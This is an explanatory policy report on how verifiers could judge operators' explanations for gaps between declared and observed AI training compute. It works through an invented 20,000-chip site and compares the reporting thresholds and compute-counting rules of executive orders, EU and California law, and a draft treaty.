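# Judging explanations for AI compute discrepancies: claims of inference, research, failed runs, idle chips and repurposed clusters

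## How declared and observed compute come apart

A compute discrepancy is a gap between the computation that an operator, the company or state running a set of AI chips, declared and the computation those chips could have done. AI chips are processors for neural network arithmetic, such as Nvidia's H100, and large data centers hold thousands of them. The verifier, which may be an inspectorate, an auditor or another state, has to decide whether the operator's explanation of the gap is good enough. Typically, the operator has declared a training run, the verifier can see a site much bigger than that run needed, and the operator replies that the other chips were serving customers, running experiments or standing idle.

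Proposals for international limits on AI focus on compute largely because it is easier to track than the other ingredients. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that has not been peer reviewed, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue that electricity is harder to monitor than compute because it has too many other uses, and that data and algorithms are harder to monitor because they take up too little physical space.

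### Units and the basic formula

Training is computation that changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference is running a finished model to produce outputs. A rollout is an output that a model generates during reinforcement learning for the developer to grade and train on. Producing a rollout looks like inference but serves training, and people disagree about which it should count as.

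Computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the training compute of that year's most powerful systems at about 10²⁵ FLOP.

A chip-hour is one chip available for one hour, whether or not it is busy. Utilization is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that a workload achieves. The two are easy to confuse: a chip can be occupied all day at low utilization, because it spends much of the day waiting for numbers to arrive from memory or from other chips. Put together:

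computation (FLOP) = number of chips × peak rate (FLOP/s) × utilization × time (seconds)

An H100 peaks at about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At 40% utilization, it performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per hour.

A verifier with access to the site can count the chips and the hours, and can look up the peak rate. Utilization is harder to determine because it depends on the software and the workload, and the operator knows it far better than any outsider. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable utilization for a given workload and cluster as an open research problem. Wasil and colleagues suggest instead converting a site's measured energy use into an approximate number of FLOP, but they warn that such coarse measurements may detect only large violations.

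### Proposals and talks in late 2026

No international agreement in force requires anyone to declare how AI chips were used, although some domestic laws impose duties when training exceeds a FLOP threshold. One proposal, by Baker and colleagues, would have organizations with large clusters confidentially declare what they own and how they use it, down to model weights, training code and data.

Two proposals from November 2026 focus on companies instead of states. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) wants AI companies to report regularly how they divide their compute, with outside auditors checking the reports. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe how this could work. The company would log every workload with its GPU-hours (the same as chip-hours), sort the workloads into categories and publish the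 split, perhaps every two weeks. Lifland, Dean and Larsen all want to use these disclosures to slow AI development.

The accounts of recent US-China talks on AI cited here do not mention declarations of compute. In September the two countries set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to official statements from both sides quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. Nine days later Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent's account in AsiaOne's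 *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that this agreement did not appear in any written statement.

It is unclear whether Washington would accept such declarations. VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", while Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* relays a Fox News report in which he said that he and Xi both want regulations. For now the United States controls who gets the chips, not how they are used. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, its Commerce Department tightened the rules again to cover chips in overseas data centers that Chinese customers rent. The United Nations is at an earlier stage. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that Secretary-General António Guterres asked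 member states at a November summit in Barbados to begin discussing a common framework for managing AI risk.

A future limit would not necessarily count FLOP either. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*. Lifland argues that compute accounts would still matter under other kinds of limits, because a developer can get around almost any limit by doing the forbidden work on chips that nobody effectively monitors.

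The tools are also unfinished. Baker and colleagues expect that operators could get around the hardware-based methods until research and infrastructure improve substantially. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centers down.

### An invented site

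No real declarations exist to examine, so this example is invented. A verifier examines a 90-day period at a site with 20,000 H100 chips. That makes 43.2 million chip-hours, or about 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at an assumed 40% utilization. The invented treaty sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for a training run. The operator has declared one run of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold and accounts for 13% of the chip-hours. The verifier asks about the remaining 87%, and the operator supplies the other rows of this table.

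| Claimed use | Share of chip-hours | Chip-hours (millions) | Capacity at 40% utilization (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared training run | 13% | 5.6 | 8.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Inference | 50% | 21.6 | 3.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Research | 15% | 6.5 | 9.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Abandoned run | 10% | 4.3 | 6.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Idle chips | 7% | 3.0 | 4.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Scientific computing | 5% | 2.2 | 3.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Total | 100% | 43.2 | 6.2 × 10²⁵ |

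The last column shows what the chips could have done rather than what they did. Any chips that really were idle did no arithmetic, and inference may have run well below 40%.

A gap of 87% is not in itself a sign of cheating. The declaration covers one job, while the observation covers everything the hardware might have done in three months, so any operator that does more than train will show a gap. But a violation would need only a small part of that gap. Running continuously at 40% utilization, the whole site could reach the threshold in about 15 days. The declared run is only 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP below the threshold, and another 1.4 million chip-hours, or 3.3% of the total, would take it over. Every row in the table is larger than that, so the verifier must check the small claims as well as the inference claim.

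An incorrect utilization figure can produce the same discrepancy even when every chip-hour is accounted for. If the declared run took exactly the 5.6 million chip-hours in the table but achieved 50% utilization instead of 40%, it would have reached 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Why each explanation is plausible, and useful

Inference is the least surprising of the five claims, because companies train models in order to run them and queries continue long after training ends. Dean and Larsen give a hypothetical disclosure in which serving customers takes 19% of compute and research to improve capabilities takes 64%. In a companion example, for a company that has agreed to slow down, customers take 51% and capabilities research 20%. A claim of 50% inference is therefore about what an operator complying with a limit might report. But an operator could easily hide a training run in that share, since a run at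 the threshold would take up only a third of it and leave the rest for real customers. The outputs of real inference can also be used for training, and Dean and Larsen want companies to log whether they are.

Research is a plausible explanation because developers constantly run experiments too small to declare individually. The 15% is enough compute for about 900 experiments, each a thousandth the size of the threshold, but it would also be enough for a single run larger than the declared one. The label "research" is imprecise too. Dean and Larsen admit that they cannot clearly define which research improves capabilities. As a partial solution, they propose that companies publish descriptions of about 30 projects, randomly sampled from the research that supposedly does not improve capabilities.

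Developers sometimes abandon large training runs because hardware fails or training becomes unstable, and an operator could reasonably see no point in declaring a model it threw away. But a stopped run can leave saved weights, and a developer can resume training from them. If the "abandoned" run was actually the first part of the declared one, the two together used 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over the threshold.

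Some idleness is normal too. Dean and Larsen's illustrative company has 7% of its compute idle, which includes downtime, new racks not yet in service and hot spares (working chips kept ready to replace broken ones). Claiming that chips are idle is attractive to an operator with something to hide because idle chips have no customers, code or outputs that a verifier could ask to see.

The remaining explanation is scientific computing, such as physical simulations, which researchers run on the same chips. An operator may rent chips to these researchers or employ its own scientists. The label is convenient for the operator because it puts the work outside a rule on AI. Baker and colleagues include non-AI uses of AI chips, alongside training and inference, among the declarations that a verifier may need to check.

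### Accurate declarations and complete ones

Baker and colleagues separate two tasks that people tend to conflate in a dispute like this one. The first is to check that declared uses are accurate, meaning that the operator did the work it claims to have done. The second is to check that a known site has no undeclared large-scale uses. Their framework also includes testing whether truthfully declared work breaks the rules, and searching for secret sites, which is unnecessary in the invented case because it assumes that the verifier has found all the chips. Lifland divides the auditing of companies in nearly the same way, except that his check for undeclared uses also covers hidden sites.

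An operator can pass either check and fail the other. It could declare the 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP run accurately but not disclose a second run nearby, or account for every chip-hour but lie about one row.

The operator's reply shifts the verifier's problem from completeness to accuracy. Before the reply, the verifier had one declared run and 87% of the chip-hours unexplained. The figures in the reply add up to exactly 100%, which settles completeness on paper but leaves the verifier with five new claims to test for accuracy. The verifier needs an independent count of chips and hours to show that the total is complete, and needs to know something about what ran on those chips to show that a claim is accurate.

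Baker and colleagues reason that a verification system is about as strong as its weakest check, because a cheating operator will target the check most likely to miss the violation. They note an exception when small violations in several places add up to a large one, and suggest adding a buffer, such as having each check look for anything above half the overall threshold. At the invented site, that would be 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 8% of the chip-hours. This buffer helps against a secret run assembled from two pieces, but not against an operator that declares a run just under the threshold and secretly adds compute to it. The missing 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP amounts to 650 chips working for the 90 days, and Baker and colleagues designed their methods to detect compute use on the scale of thousands of chips.

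## Decide which declaration rule applies: what a cluster can do or what it did

Before testing any of the operator's five claims, the verifier needs to know whether the claims, if true, would affect the operator's duty to declare, which depends on what triggers that duty. A use-based rule requires a declaration when the chips have been used in a specified way, such as for a training run above some number of FLOP. A capability-based rule applies to any cluster (a group of linked machines that can work on one job) that could do specified work, whatever its owner does with it. "Capability" here refers to the hardware, not to any AI model it produces.

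Suppose a verifier finds a large undeclared cluster, and the owner says it only runs inference. Under a use-based rule, that may be a complete answer, because an owner that trained nothing had nothing to declare. Under a capability-based rule, the owner had to declare the cluster as soon as it could perform the specified number of operations per second, even if the owner can prove that every chip served customers.

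### Executive Order 14110 and the Commerce proposal

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, contained both kinds of rule. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) required the Secretary of Commerce to collect two sets of reports. Companies developing powerful general-purpose models had to report on their training, on who held the model weights and on the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

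The order set provisional thresholds, to apply until Commerce defined its own. The model clause covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The cluster clause covered machines in a single data center, linked by networking of over 100 Gbit/s (gigabits per second), with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second "for training AI". This clause covered clusters by what they could do, so one that only ran inference still counted if it could have trained a model at that rate. Idle chips counted in full because the theoretical maximum does not depend on how busy the chips are.

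Reaching 10²⁰ operations per second takes about 101,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. But the order covered both integer and floating-point operations and didn't specify a number format. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which would lower the threshold to about 51,000 chips. Nvidia advertises double that speed for "sparse" calculations, where the chip skips some multiplications by zero, which would lower it to about 25,000. The owner of 40,000 H100s could therefore have argued that the cluster was above or below the threshold, depending on which speed they used.

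In September 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a reporting rule that fixed part of this (Federal Register, 2024). The proposal excluded sparsity and counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, but still did not name a number format. It raised the networking condition to over 300 Gbit/s and dropped the requirement that the machines sit in a single data center. The training threshold stayed at 10²⁶, and the bureau left biological models to a separate survey.

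Companies would have notified the bureau every quarter of any training run or new cluster above the thresholds, including any planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent questions, which companies would have had 30 days to answer. Those questions had to cover the training of powerful models even if only a cluster had triggered the notice, so a company that bought chips only for inference would still have had to say whether it was training anything. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds.

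Under both texts, a company could train a model of any size, but it had to report the run.

Neither is in force today. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Three days later he ordered a review of everything agencies had done under it, which left the fate of the resulting rules uncertain, according to Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. The policy database AGORA, in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, listed the Commerce proposal to implement the order as not finalized in November 2024. In June 2026 Trump signed a new order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It expands voluntary oversight of advanced models but stops short of licensing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced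 Artificial Intelligence*.

The compute thresholds in force elsewhere depend on how compute is used. As Pistillo and colleagues explain, the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained above a set amount of compute has "high-impact capabilities", and its provider must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also attach their duties to models trained with large amounts of compute. None of these duties arises from owning chips. If an operator's unexplained chips only ran finished models, the operator has no further training run to account for under these thresholds.

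### A draft treaty with much lower thresholds

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that combines the two kinds of rule. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to enforce a halt to progress toward AI that far exceeds human abilities. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to impose such a halt. They present the treaty's numbers as best guesses.

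The hardware threshold is 16 H100-equivalents, meaning the combined 16-bit peak rate of 16 H100s. Any larger cluster must be in a declared facility under continuous monitoring. Governments would register the chips' location, type, quantity and any available serial numbers, and update the register at least every 90 days. A broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction.

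Anyone planning a training run above 10²² FLOP must also first hand over the code, the data and a compute estimate, and inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing. The draft bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For further training of models that predate the treaty, the ban starts at 10²³ FLOP, because many of those models are already public and governments cannot recall them.

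Scher and colleagues chose the hardware threshold partly to fit the training thresholds. They calculate that 16 H100s, working in 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilization, would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with an undeclared cluster of the largest permitted size could therefore do a small run that should have had approval, but would need about two years to do a banned one.

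| Text | Hardware threshold | Training threshold | Effect on the invented site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁰ operations per second in one data center, with links over 100 Gbit/s | Over 10²⁶ operations (10²³ for biological data) | No duty to report |
| Commerce proposal | Over 10²⁰ operations per second without sparsity, with links over 300 Gbit/s | Over 10²⁶ operations | No duty to report |
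| Draft by Scher and colleagues | Over 16 H100-equivalents | Approval over 10²² FLOP, ban over 10²⁴ (10²³ for older models) | Duty to declare the site; declared run breaks the ban |

### The same site under different rules

The invented site's 20,000 H100s have a combined 16-bit peak of about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, a fifth of the American hardware threshold. Even their sparse 8-bit peak is below that threshold. The declared run is far below the American training threshold, and so is everything else in the operator's table combined. Nothing at the site therefore required a report under Executive Order 14110, and the operator could have ignored the verifier's questions.

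Under the MIRI draft, the site is 1,250 times over the hardware threshold, and the operator's reply makes its position worse. The declared run of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP is eight times the banned size. The abandoned run, at up to 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is also over the limit, and discarding the model afterwards does not undo the violation. Each of the 900 small experiments that could fill the research row would be exactly at the threshold above which a run needs approval. At 40% utilization, the whole site could reach that approval threshold in 21 minutes and the banned size in about 35 hours.

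If the invented treaty's training threshold is purely use-based, the operator didn't have to declare even the run it declared, and a true account of the other 87% is enough to resolve the discrepancy. Real inference, research experiments that each stay below the threshold, and idle chips are all allowed under such a rule.

If the treaty replaced that rule with a purely capability-based one, operators would have to declare any cluster above 10¹⁹ operations per second. The site has twice that capacity, so its operator would have to declare it, and none of the five explanations would excuse a failure to do so. But declaring the site would meet the operator's whole obligation, so it could then train a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the treaty's old threshold, without breaking any rule.

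### How the two rules compare

A capability-based rule is much easier to check because the verifier can count the chips and multiply by their peak rate, without estimating utilization. The hard part is finding the chips. Scher and colleagues think that data centers with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably locate sites of around 10,000. They call detection at 1,000 "unclear" and expect real difficulty below 100, so their own threshold of 16 relies on sales records, informants and domestic police as much as on satellites.

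Supporters of use-based rules can point to Pistillo and colleagues, who count it as an advantage of training compute that developers can estimate it before a run and others can verify it afterwards. That works well when the developer admits to the run, but it helps much less when the operator denies there was one, because the verifier then has no record of it to check.

The rules also expose different secrets. The cluster clause of Executive Order 14110 required companies to report only a cluster's existence, location and computing power, while the model clause extended to security measures and test results. For approved runs, the MIRI draft gives inspectors supervised access to all the training data, though they may not take any of it away. Hardware declarations can be sensitive too, because a government may not want to reveal where its intelligence agencies keep their computers. The draft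 offers such sites more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreigners. Scher and colleagues cite a nuclear precedent, the 1991 START I treaty, which put the coordinates and diagrams of weapons sites in a classified agreement.

The main drawback of a capability-based rule is that it covers harmless sites. The MIRI draft covers "every supercomputer", including machines that have never run an AI model, and would not exempt an operator's scientific computing. A high hardware threshold avoids most of this, as Commerce's estimate of at most 15 companies suggests. Use-based rules cover less harmless activity, but still some. The MIRI draft lets its technical body make exceptions for self-driving cars and medical technology, which may need large training runs and pose little of the danger the treaty addresses.

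Both kinds of threshold go out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that pace, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ in two years, and the invented site could train it in 39 hours instead of 15 days. The size of cluster worth watching would fall at the same rate. Chips also get faster, so a fixed hardware threshold catches more ordinary sites over time. The draft lets the head of its technical body change thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both agree to keep it.

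Use-based rules have another weakness, which matters when a developer attributes a discrepancy to inference. Some models perform better when they use more compute for each answer. Pistillo and colleagues point out that a developer could therefore shift compute from training to inference and get an equally capable system from a smaller training run. A rule that ignores inference would miss this. Scher and colleagues accept a version of this problem, saying that governments must also control inference once a model can do catastrophic harm just by running or can automate much of AI research. They judged that the models of August 2025 had not clearly reached that point. A verifier would need to check that judgment again before applying it to newer models.

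Operators can make far more excuses under a use-based rule, since every row of the invented table is a claim about use. Under a capability-based rule, they can still argue about which machines count as one cluster. The invented operator could split its chips between two buildings of 10,000 chips each, with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁸ operations per second per building, just under the 10¹⁹ threshold, and say that it owns two small clusters. Executive Order 14110 was open to that argument because of its single-data-center condition. The MIRI draft counts chips together if they share a site, have fast enough links or work jointly on a job, and it forbids breaking up a cluster to escape the rule. Extra conditions tend to give operators more to dispute. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered a model only if its training compute exceeded a FLOP threshold and cost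 more than $100 million, so a developer could have disputed either figure.

### Declaring by capability, judging by use

A layered rule combines both approaches. An operator must declare any cluster above a hardware threshold, and whether it trained illegally then depends on what the chips did. Claiming that the chips ran inference doesn't excuse hiding a cluster, but it can be a full defense against a charge of illegal training if the evidence supports it. Pistillo and colleagues argue that a training threshold should act as a filter that prompts closer scrutiny, and a hardware threshold can prompt that scrutiny one step earlier.

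The MIRI draft is layered in this way. Commerce's proposal was partly layered, because a cluster notice led to questions about training, but it set no limit that the answers could violate. The invented treaty also needs a hardware clause. Without one, the verifier has no clear right to ask about the 87%, and the operator has little reason to answer.

The layers work together only if the hardware threshold is low enough that nobody can do a forbidden run on an undeclared cluster in a reasonable time. Executive Order 14110 set its hardware threshold too high for this. At 40% utilization, a cluster just below it could have completed a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. That was tolerable in an order that only collected information, but in a treaty with a training limit, it would let someone break the limit on an undeclared cluster. The invented example has the same flaw, because its 10¹⁹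 hardware threshold and its training limit are each a tenth of the American figures. To make a secret run of 10²⁵ FLOP take at least a year, the treaty would have to cover clusters of about 800 H100s, which is around the size where Scher and colleagues become unsure that anyone could find them.

A layered rule also has to cover cases where the verifier cannot tell what the chips did. The MIRI draft requires owners to switch chips off, and let inspectors confirm that they stay off, if the available methods cannot give enough assurance that the chips are not doing prohibited work. At the invented site, the operator could lose half its capacity because nobody could check its inference claim, even if the claim was true. David (in Somerville) thinks a training pause today would probably mean shutting data centers down, so this might happen often. Letting unexplained chips run until someone proves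 a violation would instead favor operators that keep poor records.

The layered rule is still the best fit for a treaty that limits training but allows inference. A purely use-based rule relies on the operator to reveal the run that the verifier is looking for, and a purely capability-based rule permits that run once the operator has registered the hardware. However, the layered rule requires operators of many harmless sites to declare them and then prove how they were used. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could phase in the declarations, covering sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days and those above 10,000 over the next thirty, although they warn that a slower start gives states more time to hide chips.

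## Decide what counts as training, and close the gaps in the definition

Under a layered rule, the operator of a registered site breaks the treaty only by using too much compute to train a model, so both sides need to agree on what counts toward that total. Counting only the computation that changes a model's weights would be clear but narrow, because developers also use compute for work that improves the next model without changing any weights, such as generating its training examples. An operator could truthfully call that work inference or research.

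A counting rule, an agreed convention for what to add up and how, can settle such questions before a dispute starts. The invented operator's declared run is only 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP short of the limit, so several of the choices below could each determine whether the operator broke the treaty.

### What the EU and California add up

Two existing laws offer a starting point. The EU AI Act sets its training threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as the invented treaty's limit. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how developers should calculate a model's total. The general rule is to include all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The Commission considers a complete list impossible because methods change so fast, so it gives examples instead.

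California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller set of data), reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Orrick. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also describes the count as cumulative.

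| Work | European Commission guidelines | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | Not named, but within the general rule | Reinforcement learning counts; generating outputs is not listed separately |
| Synthetic data | Private data counts, including discarded samples; public data does not | Not listed |
| Distillation | Training the new model counts; training its parent does not | Parent not listed |
| Fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
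| Training from an old checkpoint | Counts, including the compute behind the starting weights | Counts as original run plus modification |
| Test runs and evaluations | Diagnostic tests and exploratory research do not count | Not listed |
| Project in several pieces | Counts if the developer combines the weights | Successive stages of one model count |

Legislators wrote both laws to decide which developers have safety duties, not to enforce a ceiling on training. An exclusion that spares developers some paperwork under EU law could let them evade a treaty that sets such a ceiling. California's legislators did anticipate the verifier's difficulty. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that the factors they listed for deciding who the law covers include the "external verifiability" of that decision.

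The margin of error allowed in compute estimates also leaves a gap. The European Commission accepts any estimate accurate to within 30%. The invented operator could therefore report 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith when the true figure was 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is over the limit. A treaty could instead require the estimate plus 30% to stay below the limit, which would cap declared runs at about 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

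Developers may also choose whether to estimate training compute by multiplying chips, time, peak rate and utilization, as a verifier would, or by working from the model's design. For many language models, the second method comes to about 6 × parameters × tokens, where parameters are roughly the weights and tokens are the word fragments in the training data. Of the six operations per parameter per token, two are for the forward pass, which turns an input into an output, and four are for the backward pass, which computes how to change the weights.

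These methods can disagree even when the records are perfect. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during training and calculate them again later. The guidelines exclude this recomputation. Repeating every forward pass adds two operations to the six, so a run that the design formula puts at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could have taken 1.07 × 10²⁵ on the chips. A verifier that measured the hardware would see a discrepancy even though nobody had cheated. A treaty should therefore name one method for everyone. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's research service, also identifies a need for standardized methods.

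### Rollouts and synthetic data

Synthetic data is training material that a model generated. As with rollouts, most of the compute can go into producing it rather than training on it.

In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. It must count the compute used to generate all 100, because it needed them to find the 10. Generating a sample requires only a forward pass, so it takes about a third as much compute as training the same model on it. If each sample takes one unit to generate, the developer uses 100 units on generation and 30 on training. A rule that counted only weight updates would capture 23% of the total.

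This would be enough to change the verdict on the invented site. Suppose the operator used 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 7.5% of its declared run, to train on samples selected in this way. Generating the samples would have taken another 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and brought the run up to the limit. The operator could have generated them on its inference servers, using 6.5% of the chip-hours claimed as inference.

Dean and Larsen classify reinforcement learning rollouts as "internal inference", together with evaluations and coding agents. They then divide that category by whether the work improves capabilities, which puts most rollouts in the group where a verifier would want them. But an operator that reported the category without this division could hide a lot of training in it without lying about the label.

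If a model trains on an output, the compute used to generate that output and the rejected alternatives should count toward the model's training compute, whatever the operator called the job and whenever it ran. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for US regulation, warns that companies could use a pause in training to stockpile data for later.

The Commission's exclusions leave two other gaps. Publicly accessible synthetic data does not count, because it may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. An operator could generate a dataset, post it online and leave the compute used to generate it out of its total. Failed experiments in generating data don't count either if the developer discards the results, although discarded samples from a successful effort do. An operator could divide one effort into batches and call the disappointing ones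 failed experiments. To close both gaps, a treaty could require operators to count the compute used to generate all data that they or related companies made for a project, including data they published or discarded. The only exclusion would be public data made by unrelated parties. Operators would have to record where their data came from, but an undisclosed partner could still post data on their behalf.

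Customer conversations are harder to count because the company would have served the customers anyway. Dean and Larsen put inference in a separate category if developers later train on its output, even after paraphrasing it, and give that category 2% of compute in their example. The AI Futures Project would ban training on this output, along with buying AI-generated data, because an outside company could otherwise produce and grade rollouts and sell them to the developer. A ban is simpler to audit than a share of compute, but companies would lose data that many of them use to improve ordinary products.

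### Distillation and helper models

Distillation means training one model to imitate another, usually larger model, called its parent. Under the guidelines, the new model's total excludes the compute used for its parent. This makes sense when the parent is subject to its own obligations. But under a treaty that limits the compute in each run, an operator could train a parent with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, distill it into a second model with another 9 × 10²⁴, and report two legal runs, although the second model had benefited from 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

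If the parent's compute always counted in full, anyone who trained a tiny model on a few thousand answers from a leading one would immediately break the limit. A more workable rule would add the parent's compute only when the same operator, or a company working with it, trained the parent after the treaty began. Models distilled from anyone else's parent could have a separate, lower limit, like the one in the MIRI draft for further training of older models. This rule would still overcount when a model learned little from its parent, but operators would at least know that in advance.

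Helper models raise the same problem. Reinforcement learning often uses a reward model, which scores outputs, or a value function, which predicts how well an unfinished attempt will turn out. The Commission excludes the compute used to train them. An operator could put a lot of compute into a very good grader and keep the model it graded under the limit. The exclusion does not mention running the helper, so the compute used to score rollouts would still fall under the general rule. A treaty should count the compute for both training and running the helper toward every model it helped train.

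### Fine-tuning and old checkpoints

The EU and California both count earlier training toward a model's total, so an operator cannot reset the count by fine-tuning a finished model or resuming from a checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights). But earlier training is hard to prove. The verifier at the invented site is examining only 90 days. If the declared run started from a checkpoint that had already been trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year earlier, the resulting model would be at the limit, yet the site's chip-hours for those 90 days would still balance.

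Each declaration should therefore identify the starting weights and include the compute used to train them in the new total. For weights with no records, the verifier could estimate that compute from the size of the model and a high assumption about how much data it was trained on. Operators would then have a reason to keep records, because a missing one would reduce their remaining allowance.

Training after release could also cause disputes. A recital to the EU act, which the Commission quotes, describes cumulative compute as covering work to enhance a model "prior to deployment". An operator could release a model early, keep training it and argue that the later compute doesn't count. The Commission's general rule has no such cutoff, and a treaty should leave out the recital's phrase.

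A bigger gap opens when one developer modifies another's model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that does this takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission set the threshold high to spare the great majority of developers these duties. But if a treaty copied it, three companies could in turn modify a model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, each using 30% of that original compute. None would cross the threshold, even though the final model would have taken about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total. A treaty therefore has to count all the compute used to train a model, including compute used by previous developers.

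### Test runs and evaluations

The European Commission doesn't count diagnostic work, such as evaluations and red-teaming, as training. It also excludes research that improves a model only through "lessons learnt by humans", such as small experiments that lead to a more efficient training technique. The invented operator could try to claim this second exclusion for all 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in its research row.

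The exclusion should apply only while no weights or outputs from the evaluation or test run go into later training. If any do, the whole test should count. An evaluation becomes a source of rollouts if the developer trains on the transcripts, and a test run becomes the first stage of a real one if the developer keeps the weights. A size limit would help too, since an operator could otherwise describe a run of almost any size as a test and decide later whether to keep the result.

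The reference to humans may also become hard to apply. AI companies increasingly use AI models to run and interpret experiments, as the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, describes in its proposals on automated research. If a model draws the lesson and writes the improved training code, the exclusion, read literally, would no longer apply, but an operator would reply that the experiment is the same as before. A rule based on whether weights or data pass into the new model avoids this dispute, because it doesn't depend on who learned the lesson.

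The definition still doesn't count what developers learn from experiments, and a year of them can make the next training run far more effective without adding to that run's compute total. Closing that gap would mean counting all research, and even then the total would not measure capability precisely. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* describes training compute as an increasingly unreliable proxy for what models can do, partly because their abilities also depend on the tools they can use. That is a reason to review the limit regularly, but verifiers still need a fixed way of counting between reviews.

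### One project in several pieces

An operator could also stay under the limit by dividing a project among several jobs, sites or companies. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) compares this to splitting a bank deposit to avoid a reporting threshold. It also proposes an aggregation rule for cloud companies, which rent out chips and can see some of what each customer does with them.

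The cloud company would first compare each job with thresholds for total operations, operations per second and the speed of the links between machines. A job above all three would count as training, and a job above only some of them as "potentially training". For a legal limit of 10²⁶ operations, Seferis and Fist suggest setting the total-operations threshold at 10²⁴, so that a piece of a training run a hundredth the size of the limit would still be flagged. The company would then add up a customer's flagged jobs if they ran one after another, or at the same time while exchanging more than a set amount of data. A combined total or rate above the limit would lead to an inspection.

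They assume developers want to finish training within about 18 months, so they set the rate low enough that anyone staying below it would need three or four years to train a leading model. For the invented treaty, a three-year minimum works out to about 270 H100s at 40% utilization. The smallest use in the operator's table is 1,000 chips, so the rule could require inspecting nearly everything at the site. It would be more useful for spotting one suspicious customer among thousands of small ones.

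Detection also requires cooperation between cloud companies. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten of them can support the largest training runs, and that all of them record the necessary measurements, verify their customers' identities, and share reports on large jobs with each other or a regulator. They acknowledge that this sharing is only partly in place. They base their conclusion that detection is probably feasible on these assumptions rather than on trials with real workloads, so they have no false alarm rate.

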